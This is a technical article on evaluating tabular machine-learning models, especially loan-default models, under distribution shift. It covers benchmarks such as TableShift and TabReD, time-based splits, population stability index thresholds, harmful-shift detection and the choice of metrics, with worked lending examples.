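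Hospital readmission is more informative. The share of diabetic patients readmitted rises from 41.6% in the baseline data to 49.4% among those who came through the emergency room, so always predicting "not readmitted" would lose 7.8 points of accuracy. NODE, a neural network that imitates an ensemble of decision trees, falls 3.5 points, from 65.9% to 62.4%. Its lead over always predicting "not readmitted" grows from 7.5 points to 11.8, so at least part of what it learned still works for emergency patients.

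### What the 15 tasks showed

Across 19 methods and all 15 tasks, accuracy on the held-out group rose with baseline accuracy (correlation 0.81). Part of this correlation comes from pooling easy and hard tasks. Most models predict unemployment with 96% or 97% accuracy in both populations, while no model exceeds 66% on readmission in either. The trend also appears within some tasks. In predicting who receives food stamps, for example, CatBoost has one of the best scores in both populations, and the weakest methods do badly in both. But baseline accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the particular models a bank is considering. On hypertension, LightGBM and XGBoost are less than one percentage point apart at baseline (67.8% and 67.1%) but almost five points apart on overweight and obese people (63.4% and 58.8%).

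No method, including those designed for distribution shift, consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. Averaged over the tasks, CatBoost reached 99.4% of the best held-out accuracy any method achieved. Group DRO, one of the methods designed for shift, gives extra weight during training to whichever group of rows the model currently predicts worst, such as one of the training regions. Gardner and colleagues report weak evidence that such methods shrink the gap, and find that they do so by lowering baseline accuracy instead of raising accuracy on the held-out group.

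Their results for individual tasks suggest that even this is too generous. They did not run group DRO and six related methods on the tutoring task, because its roughly 700 training schools made the methods impractical. That task has the largest gap in the benchmark, and it still counts in the averages of the ordinary models. Leaving it out for everyone gives the last column:

| Method | Average baseline accuracy | Average held-out accuracy | Gap as published | Gap on the same nine tasks |
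|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Plain neural network | 84.5% | 77.4% | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| CatBoost | 86.2% | 79.4% | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| XGBoost | 85.7% | 78.3% | 7.4 | 4.5 |

On the same nine tasks, group DRO has about the same gap as the plain neural network that it modifies, and a larger gap than CatBoost. The other six methods have even larger gaps. Gardner and colleagues also combined group DRO with three stronger networks on five tasks and found little or no evidence of a smaller gap. An auditor should therefore not expect a small degradation just because a model was trained with a robust method.

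Their third finding is that the gap grows with the change in the outcome rate. They measure that change by its square, which is (0.569 − 0.255)² = 0.099 for HELOC. The squared change has a correlation of about 0.7 with the gap and, together with baseline accuracy, explains 99% of the variation in held-out accuracy. The relationship is partly arithmetic, because a model that always predicts the more common outcome loses one percentage point of accuracy for each point the rarer outcome's share rises. Many of the models in the comparison, including nearly all those for sepsis, behave this way.

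Methods designed to handle a change in the outcome rate did not close the gap. On public health insurance, one of them scored 77.6% and 36.4%, again the same as a constant prediction, while CatBoost scored 81.4% and 69.0%. Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the gap and their measures of covariate shift and concept shift, but they describe those measures as approximations.

### Foundation models and additive models

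TableShift dates from 2023, before the foundation models that now do best on many tables. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran nine of these models on HELOC, Childhood Lead and Voting, using the training rows as a prompt, with no tuning. The gaps in AUC ranged from 0.003 on Voting to 0.060 on Childhood Lead, though two models, TabFM and LimiX, were too demanding to run on Voting.

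The change of metric matters more here than the change of models. Accuracy falls far more on HELOC than on Childhood Lead, but AUC falls more on Childhood Lead. AUC measures how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who don't, so it doesn't fall merely because the outcome becomes more common. The small gaps are therefore not evidence that foundation models withstand shifts that older models could not, and Loza and colleagues conclude that the new models have no inherent robustness. Models with a higher baseline again tended to do better on the held-out groups.

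Their figures cannot support much finer conclusions. The HELOC baseline comes from 278 borrowers, about 71 of whom fell behind. At an AUC near 0.72, the standard error is nearly 0.04, so the 95% interval around the baseline alone is wider than the largest gap in the study. Childhood Lead has more baseline rows but only about 43 children with high lead. Repeating each run with five random seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the test rows stay the same. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since an unusually easy set of 278 borrowers would produce a gap for all nine models.

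Loza and colleagues state that every model did worse on the held-out groups, but their comparison of pre-training methods includes some negative gaps, which would mean a model improved. In the same comparison, they class TabFM as pre-trained on real data, but then say it was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. They also call a change in the outcome rate the most damaging kind of shift, although HELOC, their example of it, came second to Childhood Lead.

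*Beyond IID* tests 11 models, three of them foundation models, on many more datasets. On time splits with up to 100,000 training rows, the foundation models were competitive with boosted trees and conventional neural networks. When the test rows came from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country, the trees and conventional networks did better. A foundation model that predicts well for next year's customers in a bank's current market may therefore not do as well in a new one.

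GA²Ms, a simpler kind of model, may have an advantage when the held-out rows fall in a region of inputs that the training data doesn't cover. They are additive models, which predict by summing curves for single features and surfaces for pairs of features. An auditor can plot and read these curves and surfaces. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared a GA²M with LightGBM on 22 tables with a numerical outcome. They measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average outcome.

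Smooth models may have an advantage over decision trees because they can interpolate across gaps in the training data. Suppose the default rate falls in a straight line from 30% at an income of 40,000 to 10% at 56,000, and the training data contain nobody in between. A decision tree puts its boundary halfway, at 48,000, and predicts 30% for an applicant who earns 47,000. A smooth curve through the two ends predicts about 21%, which matches the true rate. If the true rate instead dropped suddenly at 48,000, the tree would be more accurate.

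Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the additive model's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 tables. The average difference was 0.247 (p = 0.006), but two tables account for more than half of the summed difference, and the median is about 0.12. The shifts also differ in kind from those in TableShift. A search algorithm held out a region of each table that a simpler model, trained on the remaining rows, would predict badly. These regions are not defined by place or period, and the study dropped tables on which both models failed or both did very well. The results are fair evidence that smoothness helps a model predict within gaps in its training data, but not yet evidence that it helps in a new place or year.

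### Testing on a later period

For a lender, the most natural split is by time. An out-of-time test scores the model on rows from a later period than its training data. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) describes time-based splits as standard industry practice for data collected over time, and cites work from finance and health insurance. Researchers who compare tabular models have mostly used random splits instead.

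A random split can overstate a model's future performance, because the training rows include data from the same conditions as the test rows. Suppose the lender's applications come equally from 2022 and 2023. Salaried applicants default at 15% in both years, but the rate among the self-employed rises from 25% to 55%. The table includes the central bank's interest rate at the time of application, which identifies the year.

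Under a random split, the model learns to predict default for self-employed applicants from 2023 and repayment for everyone else. It misclassifies 25% of self-employed applicants in 2022 and 45% in 2023, so its overall error is 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 15% = 19%. A model trained only on 2022 predicts repayment for everyone. Its error is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 15% = 17% on held-out rows from 2022 and 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 15% = 23% on 2023. The out-of-time test gives the 23% error that the lender faced at the end of 2022 and shows the 6-point degradation, while the random split gives 19% and does not reveal the change.

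Loan data also need a gap between the training and test periods, because outcomes take time to observe. If the outcome is serious arrears within 24 months, the training period should end 24 months before the test period starts. A model that goes into use in January 2024 can learn only from loans granted by January 2022. If an auditor trains it on loans granted up to December 2023 and tests it on loans granted from January 2024, the training data include outcomes from 2024 and 2025, when the test borrowers were also repaying.

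How much random splitting overstates performance depends on the data and the metric. On US flight delays, *Aeolus* (2025) reports that random splitting raised AUC by an average of 0.057 across seven models compared with splitting by time. For a plain neural network, AUC rose from 0.600 to 0.645, but accuracy was almost the same (68.9% on the time split and 68.8% on the random one), so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

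#### What TabReD found

Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets from earlier comparisons of tabular models. Of those without other faults, 53 contained data that was collected over time and might have drifted, but only 15 of these had the timestamps needed to split by date. Another 11 of the 100 leaked information, for instance because near-duplicate rows appeared on both sides of the split.

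The eight replacement datasets all have timestamps and many more features than usual. Four came from Kaggle competitions, including one with 1.5 million loans and 696 features, and four came from a large technology company's systems for predicting things such as delivery times. The model trains on the earliest rows, the developer tunes it on later ones, and the test uses the latest.

When Rubachev and colleagues replaced random splits with temporal ones, the ranking of the models changed and XGBoost's lead narrowed. Boosted trees and a simple neural network with a better encoding of numerical features did best on average. Most of the more elaborate networks that had looked like improvements on earlier benchmarks brought no benefit, though those benchmarks also had fewer features, which could also explain the difference. For a bank, the change in ranking matters more than a small drop in score,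 because a random split can lead it to choose the wrong model.

A tester who splits data chronologically must still choose the training and test periods. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) proposes another way of dividing the same eight datasets by time. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) shows how much the choice of training period can change the test. In one experiment on flight delays, the training flights are from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and the test flights are from 2024. In another, a weather model trains on late spring and predicts July, and adding more rows from late spring does not supply the missing seasons. An auditor should therefore report the training period along with the test period, since the degradation depends on both.

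### One past change is a single draw

An out-of-time test with many rows can give a false sense of certainty. With 50,000 loans from 2023, an auditor can measure precisely how much performance the model lost that year, but has observed only one year-to-year change. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, shows how much the result can depend on the starting date. From one date, a random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than a test on the next day's data for all three models. From another, the difference was at most 0.001 in either direction, so an auditor who had tried only that date would have concluded that time made no difference.

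Repeating the test over different periods gives the auditor a range of degradations instead of one. *Beyond IID* moves the cut-off back through the data and, each time, trains on everything before it and tests on the period just after it. It stops when less than half of the data would remain for training. *Drift Happens* (2026) tests each period's model on held-out rows from that period and earlier ones, which provide the baseline, and then on every later period in full. For loan defaults, Leest and colleagues test on up to 20 separate monthly batches after the training period. But neighbouring months share the same economy, so 20 months provide much less information than 20 independent draws, and a lender whose records begin after the last recession can't test a model on a recession by moving the cut-off.

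A recorded split also changes many things at once. Low scorers in HELOC differ from high scorers in their debts, payment histories, rate of arrears and whatever else led the outside firm to give them low scores. The total degradation doesn't show which of these differences caused it, so it is a poor guide to situations where only some of them change. Separating the causes takes further analysis.

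The split variable is often one that somebody happened to record, and this limitation is the hardest to repair. TableShift's poverty threshold of 1.3 follows the survey's categories, and its 47-hour limit for sepsis is the 80th percentile of stays. The public lead data omit children aged one to five, so no split of those data can test the model on them, although lead is especially dangerous to young children. Most of the datasets that Rubachev and colleagues examined and thought might have drifted couldn't support a time split. Similarly, a lender can't use its records to test a model on applicants it refused, because the records contain no outcomes for them in any region or year.

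An auditor who uses a recorded split has to assume very little, whereas one who raises every income by 20% has to guess how debts and defaults would respond. In a recession, incomes fall while card balances grow, some applicants lose their jobs and others stop applying, and the lender may tighten its own rules. A later year's records reflect all of these changes as they occurred together, including changes nobody thought to specify. They also reflect any change in how people with the same recorded features repay, which reweighting by features misses. This matters especially for time splits, since *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) describes such concept shift as the main way tabular data changes over time.

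This is also why several studies that construct scenarios checked them against recorded shifts, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did with Hospital B. An auditor can do the same with a single past year. If reweighting the 2022 loans to the 2023 mix of applicants gives a predicted error of 18%, but the actual error on the 2023 loans is 23%, then a scenario that changed only the mix of applicants would have missed most of that year's increase in error.

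## Which shifts are worth testing

An auditor who can select, reweight, edit and split rows can build more scenarios than any lender could act on, and some of them will make any model look bad. A short argument sets out the difficulty:

1. A model that makes mistakes on some inputs does badly on any population concentrated on those inputs.
2. Every imperfect model therefore fails under some shift.
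3. So a failed scenario counts against a model only if there is a reason to test that shift.
4. The data alone do not supply the reason.

Nguyen and colleagues prove an exact version of the claim about concentrated mistakes. Let r be a row's frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one, and let ℓ be 1 if the model gets the row wrong and 0 if it gets it right. As long as the new population contains no kind of row that the old one lacks,

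loss of accuracy = E[(r − 1) ℓ]

where E is the average over the old population. Rows that the model gets right drop out of the formula, so the loss depends only on how much more common the shift makes the mistakes. In the advertising campaign, r is 2.5 for the self-employed, whose misclassified rows are 5% of the data, and 0.625 for salaried applicants, whose misclassified rows are 8%. The loss is 1.5 × 5% − 0.375 × 8% = 4.5 points, as before.

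Whether every imperfect model fails some shift depends on which shifts the auditor allows. If a shift may select on outcomes, one mistake is enough to make a model fail, because its accuracy is zero on a population made up of copies of that row. If a shift may select only on employment type, the loan model's error can't exceed 25%, its error rate among the self-employed, so the model would pass every such test for a lender that could tolerate that rate. If concept shift is allowed, every fixed model fails some shift, because it would be wrong about everyone if the applicants it expects to repay defaulted and the others repaid.

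Better training is unlikely to make a model resilient to every shift. Nguyen and colleagues argue that anything that prepares a model for one family of shifts makes it perform worse on another. They compared TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, with a version trained to expect gradual drift. On eight harmful shifts, the drift-trained version was more accurate on two and less accurate on six, with an average drop of 2.2 points. But six of the eight datasets came from images or text, far from the kind of drift this version was trained for, so the result is weak evidence for the general claim.

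Testers can always find some shift that makes a model fail, so finding one is little evidence against the model. A bank deciding whether to accept the model needs to know whether the population it fails on could turn up, and the bank can't learn that from the test set. Suppose two lenders have identical loan records and the same model, but only one is about to advertise through the accounting-software firm. The 50/50 scenario matters only to that lender. Dated records help somewhat. If the self-employed share has moved between 15% and 28% over ten years, 25% is plainly worth testing. But treating 28% as a ceiling assumes that the lender will keep doing business as it has.

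### Purpose, curves and the size of shift a model survives

The most direct way to choose scenarios is to base them on the model's intended use. Sudjianto and Zhang point out that even a correct model creates risk when a bank uses it in conditions beyond its design scope. They recommend starting from the business purpose, identifying what can go wrong, translating it into metrics and setting a threshold of acceptable risk. For the loan model, the known threat is the campaign and the threshold might be an error of 16%, so 17.5% is a failure that matters to the lender. The reason for testing this shift comes from the model's use, not from the data. But whoever describes the intended use also determines the tests. A developer could describe it so narrowly that it excludes every difficult scenario, so the auditor should write a separate list before seeing any results.

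An auditor might report the error over a range of shifts rather than at a single point. If s is the self-employed share of applicants, the loan model's error is 10% + 15% × s. Suppose a rival model is wrong for 17% of self-employed and 14% of salaried applicants, so its error is 14% + 3% × s. The loan model is more accurate when s is below one third and less accurate when it is above. A test at a single value of s would not show this reversal. But the lender still has to judge which side of one third the market will be on, and the curve covers only changes in the self-employed share. Another auditor could draw a curve for broker use instead.

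Reporting the size of the largest shift a model can tolerate has a similar limitation. A rise in the self-employed share from 20% to 40% has a PSI of about 0.2 and brings the loan model's error to its 16% limit. A fall from 20% to 6% has almost the same PSI but lowers the error to 10.9%. The size of a shift is informative only if its direction is stated, and the auditor needs a reason for choosing that direction.

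### Five criteria for a scenario

The replies narrow the choice without removing it. An auditor can go further by asking whether a scenario meets five criteria:

1. Its rows could reach the model.
2. The change could happen in this deployment.
3. The change matters to the decision that the model informs.
4. The auditor can get outcomes for the rows.
5. Some model could do well on them.

Edited data often contain impossible rows. Suppose a scenario lowers every age by 15 years to represent a younger market but leaves years employed unchanged. A 45-year-old with 22 years of employment becomes a 30-year-old who started work at eight. Deleting such rows unintentionally removes applicants with long employment records and keeps those with short ones. However, if the scenario represents a fault in the date-of-birth field that makes everyone look 15 years younger, the auditor should keep these rows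 because they are what the model will receive.

Whether a change could happen depends on the deployment. Moving a sepsis model to a new hospital is worth testing if the developer plans to sell it, but there is little reason to test this if only the first hospital will use the model. A new loan product for students could bring in applicants from outside the overlap, so reweighting the old applicants would not represent this shift. A recession is worth testing even if the lender's records do not include one, because recessions have happened before. An unlikely change still meets the criterion if it is possible, because a rare event can cause a large loss.

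The same shift can matter to one decision and not to another. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and a shift makes the model predict 2% for applicants who really default at 4%. The lender would accept these applicants either way. But *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that banks also use these predictions to set the price of credit and to calculate provisions for losses. For those uses, predicting half the true risk matters a great deal. The paper also describes two features that shift at once, one raising predicted risk and the other lowering it, so that the average stays the same. An analyst who watches only the average would miss this, although the lender would be approving different people.

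Outcomes may be missing for the shift that matters most, as they are for refused applicants and most edited rows. The lender could accept a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and wait a year or two to see whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of the loans. Without such a pilot, the auditor should list the scenario as an untested risk, because leaving it out of the report would make the model look safer than the evidence supports.

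When the shifted rows are unlike anything in training, it is hardest to judge whether any model could do well. Nguyen and colleagues gave TabPFN forest records from 2,000 to 2,500 metres and tested it above 3,000 metres, where subalpine conifers replace the mixed forest. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9%. A model trained on high-altitude rows could presumably do much better, but one that has seen only the lower forest can learn little about which trees dominate higher up. The failure is therefore a better reason to collect data from higher up than to prefer a competing model trained on the same rows. More data would not help where chance limits accuracy, as it does for the self-employed, on whom even a perfect model is only 60% accurate.

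### A large shift can be harmless

The size of a shift is not one of the five criteria, because a large shift can leave a model's error unchanged. If the share of applications made by phone rises from 20% to 80%, the PSI of that column is 1.66, about four times the PSI for the advertising campaign. But if the loan model is wrong equally often for phone applicants and everyone else, its error stays at 13%.

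A shift in a column the model doesn't use can still increase its error. A model that predicts a 20% risk for everyone doesn't use employment type, but its error rises from 20% to 27.5% after the campaign because it classifies everyone as likely to repay and the new applicants default more often. The error rises when mistakes are more common among the people whose numbers have grown.

Concept shift can raise a model's error while every population stability index (PSI) stays at zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard for collecting overdue debts, which can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make customers less able to pay. More generally, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) states that covariate shift is the only kind of shift identifiable without outcomes.

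A large PSI can also come from a change in how lenders record people. In another example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard classes customers with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high-risk. A new lender then checks the whole population for marketing, which adds one enquiry to every file without making anyone riskier. Du Pisanie and colleagues say this kind of change has no real effect on the model's accuracy, but their own example suggests otherwise, since the scorecard now overstates the risk of everyone who moved from two enquiries to three. The PSI would rise in the same way if customers really had started seeking more credit, so the bank has to investigate the cause.

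### Where the 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds come from

Many banks compare the population stability index (PSI) with two fixed thresholds. Below 0.1 they do nothing, between 0.1 and 0.25 they investigate, and above 0.25 they consider rebuilding the model. The thresholds come from an example by Lewis, an early writer on credit scoring. Two widely read textbooks repeated them, while hinting that they were arbitrary, and they became a rule of thumb.

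By this rule, the advertising campaign, with a PSI of 0.42, might require a new model. The label shift described earlier has a PSI of 0.01 for employment type and would require no action, although it adds 8 points of error, compared with 4.5 for the campaign.

The thresholds also have a statistical problem. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use them without reference to how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Both rates depend on the number of rows and bins. Even when the population hasn't changed, a new sample's shares q differ a little from the original shares p. For small differences, each term of the PSI is close to (q − p)²/p. The sum of these terms, multiplied by the number of new rows m, is Pearson's chi-square statistic, which averages k − 1 when there are k bins. So with no change at all,

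average PSI ≈ (k − 1) / m

The chi-square distribution also gives the value that an unchanged population would exceed only 5% of the time:

| New rows | Bins | Average PSI with no change | Exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.095 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

With 200 new rows, about 2% of unchanged populations exceed 0.1 with ten bins and about 39% with twenty, so a small branch that switched to finer bins would get many more false alarms. These figures treat the original shares as exact, and a small original sample would raise them further.

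Sudjianto and Burakov propose replacing the thresholds with a formal test that controls both error rates. This would fix the false alarms in small samples, but in large samples the test can flag shifts too small to matter. Among 100,000 applicants, a rise in the self-employed share from 20% to 20.5% is statistically significant, although it adds less than a tenth of a point to the loan model's error. Du Pisanie and colleagues criticize both approaches because rules of thumb lack a statistical justification and significance tests become doubtful at the sample sizes banks have. They suggest measuring effect size or the overlap between the two distributions. For the campaign, the overlap is 70%, which is easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.42. But they acknowledge that none of these measures shows how a shift affects the predictions.

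Binning also causes problems. Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, points out that the PSI ignores the order of the bins. If three income bins each hold a third of applicants, moving a tenth of all applicants from the lowest bin to the middle one gives the same value as moving them to the highest. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that a single small bin can dominate the index. Their example is an income bracket whose share falls from 10% to 8% among good borrowers and rises from 0.1% to 0.5% among bad ones, but those changes contribute only about 0.004 and 0.006, too little to support the warning. A bracket that grew from 0.1% to 5% of applicants would support it, because that change alone would add 0.19.

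### Defining a shift by its harm

If distance is a poor guide, testers can look only for shifts that make the model worse. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) does this by tracking the model's error. In one simulation, a logistic regression fits the original data well, but its straight boundary matches the true one only where those data lie. When the inputs shift, the model fails even though P(Y|X) stays the same, and the method detects the harm after a small number of rows. But tracking the error requires outcomes, which a lender gets late.

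The 2022 hypothesis test, the Detectron, does not need outcomes. It trains an ensemble of models and measures how readily they reject the new rows. It has been proven to detect covariate shift in idealised settings, but not to detect whether that shift is harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues define harm by the loss of accuracy. They call a shift harmful if the loss is larger than chance would plausibly produce, using the threshold

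Δ* = √(ln(1/0.05) / N)

where N is the number of rows tested in each population. With 1,280 rows, the threshold is 4.8 points. Their tabular datasets gave these results for TabPFN:

| Dataset | Reference group | Shifted group | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Men | Women | −9.5 |
| Hospital readmission | Emergency admissions | Planned admissions | −2.3 |
| Taiwan credit default | University education | Graduate school | 2.8 |
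| Income survey | One US state | Another state | 3.1 |
| Bank telemarketing | May–August 2008 | October–November 2008 | 4.4 |
| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary | 15.5 |
| Forest cover | 2,000–2,500 metres | Above 3,000 metres | 83.5 |

Only the last two count as harmful. But the threshold measures sampling noise, so it shrinks as the test set grows. With ten times as many rows it would be 1.5 points, and the same losses on the credit, survey and telemarketing data would count as harmful without any change in the model or the populations. At 4.8 points, the advertising campaign also counts as harmless, although it raises the loan model's error by a third. A lender should base the limit on how much it can afford to lose, and use the noise threshold only to check that the loss is real.

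The telemarketing split fits the criteria for a good scenario fairly well. The calls are real, the outcomes are known, and the two periods fall before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly. A bank could face such a crisis again. The months also differ in season, so the crisis may not explain the whole loss. CALD, the monitor that Nguyen and colleagues propose, raised an alarm on at least 98% of the later batches. They count these as false alarms because the loss was only 4.4 points, but a bank might have wanted the alarms just after a financial crisis.

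The education split in the Taiwan data is harder to defend as a resilience test, because no event is likely to replace all of a bank's university-educated clients with postgraduates. The rows and outcomes are real, though, and the two groups differ in credit limits and payment patterns. The split makes more sense as a test of detectors, because such a test should include visible shifts that do little damage.

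In the clearest such example, from census data, TabPFN was much more accurate on women than on men, partly because fewer women in the 1994 data had high incomes. Even so, 12 of the 15 competing detectors raised an alarm on every batch of women. CALD's test statistic separated the two groups perfectly, but CALD raised no alarm because the statistic moved in the direction that doesn't trigger one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no monitor based on features alone can match harm perfectly, since it also responds to changes among the rows that the model gets right.

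### The choice of reference period

A gain or loss of accuracy also depends on which population the auditor starts from. Nguyen and colleagues call a batch of data in-distribution when it comes from the same feature distribution as their calibration batches. This definition avoids setting an arbitrary cut-off on density or distance for "familiar" inputs, but whether a batch is in-distribution then depends on the chosen reference sample.

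Suppose 20% of the lender's applicants were self-employed in the year before the campaign, 50% in the year of the campaign and 35% this month. With the error rates within each group unchanged, the loan model's error this month is 15.25%. Three reasonable references give three different results:

| Reference | Self-employed share | PSI of this month | Baseline error | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
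| Year before the campaign | 20% | 0.12 | 13% | 2.25 |
| Campaign year | 50% | 0.09 | 17.5% | −2.25 |
| Both years, equally weighted | 35% | 0 | 15.25% | 0 |

Du Pisanie and colleagues compare current customers with those in the data used to develop the scorecard. The development data is usually the right reference for an auditor, because the comparison tests whether the model still suits the population it serves. A bank that moves the reference forward every year can miss a slow change. If the self-employed share rises by four points a year, from 20% to 48% over seven years, the PSI from one year to the next never reaches 0.01. After seven years, the PSI relative to the first year is 0.37, and the loan model's error has risen by 4.2 points.

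## Measuring the drop against a baseline

Suppose the lender has two candidates to replace its loan model. On held-out rows from before the advertising campaign, model A is 90% accurate and model B is 84% accurate. On the campaign's 50/50 mix of applicants, A falls to 82% and B to 80%. B's accuracy drops half as much as A's (4 points against 8), but A is more accurate on both populations, so a lender that chose the model with the smaller drop would make more mistakes on both.

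Degradation is a model's drop from its own in-distribution baseline. An auditor can also compare the model with one trained on the shifted population, a predictor that ignores the inputs, or a rival model on the same scenario. Suppose a model trained on applicants from the 50/50 population reaches 83% accuracy on that population. The default rate after the shift is 27.5%, so predicting repayment for everyone is right 72.5% of the time.

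| Compared with | Model A (82%) | Model B (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own baseline | 8 points lower | 4 points lower |
| A model trained on the shifted population (83%) | 1 point lower | 3 points lower |
| "Everyone repays" (72.5%) | 9.5 points higher | 7.5 points higher |
| The other candidate | 2 points higher | 2 points lower |

The first row shows that the lender, which approved A expecting one mistake in ten applicants, will get almost one in five. The second shows that retraining would recover only 1 of the 8 lost points. The third shows that A still has nearly all its skill. Predicting "everyone repays" was right 80% of the time before the campaign, and A's lead over that baseline has shrunk only from 10 points to 9.5. The last row matters most for choosing between the candidates.

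B's smaller gap would become an advantage if the campaign brought in many more self-employed applicants than expected. If the error rates within each employment group stay the same, both models lose accuracy in proportion to the rise in the self-employed share. Both are 78% accurate when that share reaches 65%, and B is more accurate above that. How two models compare can also depend on the kind of shift. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), XGBoost was more accurate than the foundation model TabPFN v2 under both concept shift and covariate shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift.

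### What was achievable

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, explains why a model's own baseline can mislead. One of its tasks is to find wheat heads in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Farmers plant wheat more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to detect. If the North American images are harder, a model trained on images from that region would also score badly, and the drop from the European baseline would overstate the harm from the shift. In the loan example, the self-employed are the harder group.

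The cleanest comparison is to train a second model on the shifted population and score both models on the same shifted rows. The second model needs about as much training data as the first, and a lender rarely has that many outcomes from a new population. With too few rows, the second model will perform poorly and its score will understate what is achievable on that population. If model A beat a model trained on 400 new applicants, the most likely explanation would be the shortage of data.

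*WILDS* therefore often uses a compromise that replaces part of the original training data with shifted rows and keeps the training set about the same size. On the wheat task, the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% on the shifted images, while the model trained only on the original regions scored 49.6%. Both models were tested on the same images, so harder test images can't explain the 13.7-point difference. The compromise can still understate the performance achievable on shifted data, since one model has to fit two populations.

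### How the metric changes the verdict

If the default rate rises from 10% to 30%, the accuracy of a rule that predicts every applicant will repay falls from 90% to 70%. The rule has lost no skill, because it never distinguished one applicant from another. Its AUC is 0.5 both times, the same as for random guessing.

The Brier score (the average squared residual) gives more detail. A forecast of 10% for everyone scores 0.09 before the change and 0.25 after it. Forecasting the new rate of 30% for everyone would score 0.21 after the change. So 0.12 of the 0.16 increase arises because a 30% outcome is harder to predict than a 10% one. The other 0.04 comes from forecasting the old rate, which is now wrong by 0.2 (0.2² = 0.04).

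Two further measures use the model's predicted probabilities. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual default rates. For example, 15% of applicants with a predicted risk of 15% should default.

The perfect model from earlier, which predicts a 40% risk for self-employed applicants and 15% for salaried ones, shows how each measure responds to each kind of shift. The last column gives the average difference between an applicant's predicted and true risk.

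| Population | Default rate | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 80% | 0.625 | 0.150 | 0.473 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 27.5% | 72.5% | 0.657 | 0.184 | 0.548 | 0 |
| Concept shift | 22% | 78% | 0.663 | 0.154 | 0.481 | 2 points |
| Label shift | 40% | 60% | 0.625 | 0.257 | 0.731 | 19 points |

Under the covariate shift, every predicted probability is still exactly correct. Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss get worse only because more applicants are hard to predict. AUC improves because the two groups are now the same size, so a randomly chosen defaulter and payer are more likely to come from different groups.

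Under the label shift, AUC is the only measure that doesn't change. The average predicted risk is 21%, while 40% of applicants default.

AUC can also rise when a model has become worse. In the concept shift, 20 more self-employed applicants default, so the model understates that group's risk by 10 points. But the model already ranked the self-employed as riskier, so the extra defaults raise AUC. If the same 20 defaults had occurred among salaried applicants, AUC would have fallen to 0.605.

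*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains the pattern. AUC depends on P(X|Y), which stays the same under a label shift, and calibration depends on P(Y|X), which stays the same under a covariate shift. When the features cause the outcome, as they usually do in forecasts of a patient's future health, a new mix of patients should therefore change AUC but not calibration. In diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms, the reverse should hold. Van Amsterdam tested this on published cardiovascular models and found that AUC varied more among the forecasting models. The comparison is uneven, however, because only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models.

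Two populations can differ meaningfully even when AUC and calibration both stay the same. Van Amsterdam argues that they can't, but he gives an example in which the mix changes and opposite effects on AUC cancel out. His advice is still useful: stable calibration alongside a changed AUC is better evidence of a robust forecasting model than no change in either.

A model stays calibrated under covariate shift only if its predictions are right for each kind of applicant. A model that predicts a 20% risk for everyone passes a calibration check at baseline, where 20% of applicants default. After the advertising campaign, its predictions are 7.5 percentage points too low, although P(Y|X) hasn't changed.

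### Ranking, pricing and cut-offs

A collections team that can phone only 200 customers a day needs to know whom to call first. AUC suits this use because it measures only the order of the scores. AUC and the KS score both depend only on P(X|Y), so a label shift leaves them unchanged.

To set interest rates, the lender needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. After the label shift, the model predicts a 15% risk for salaried applicants who default at 32%, so the lender would charge them far too little. A calibration check detects this error but doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes between applicants, so the auditor should report the Brier score or log loss as well. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an applicant defaults after the model gave a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the log loss for that row rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the Brier score rises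 only from 0.980 to 0.998. Log loss is therefore better for portfolios in which most risks are tiny, although a few rows can dominate the average.

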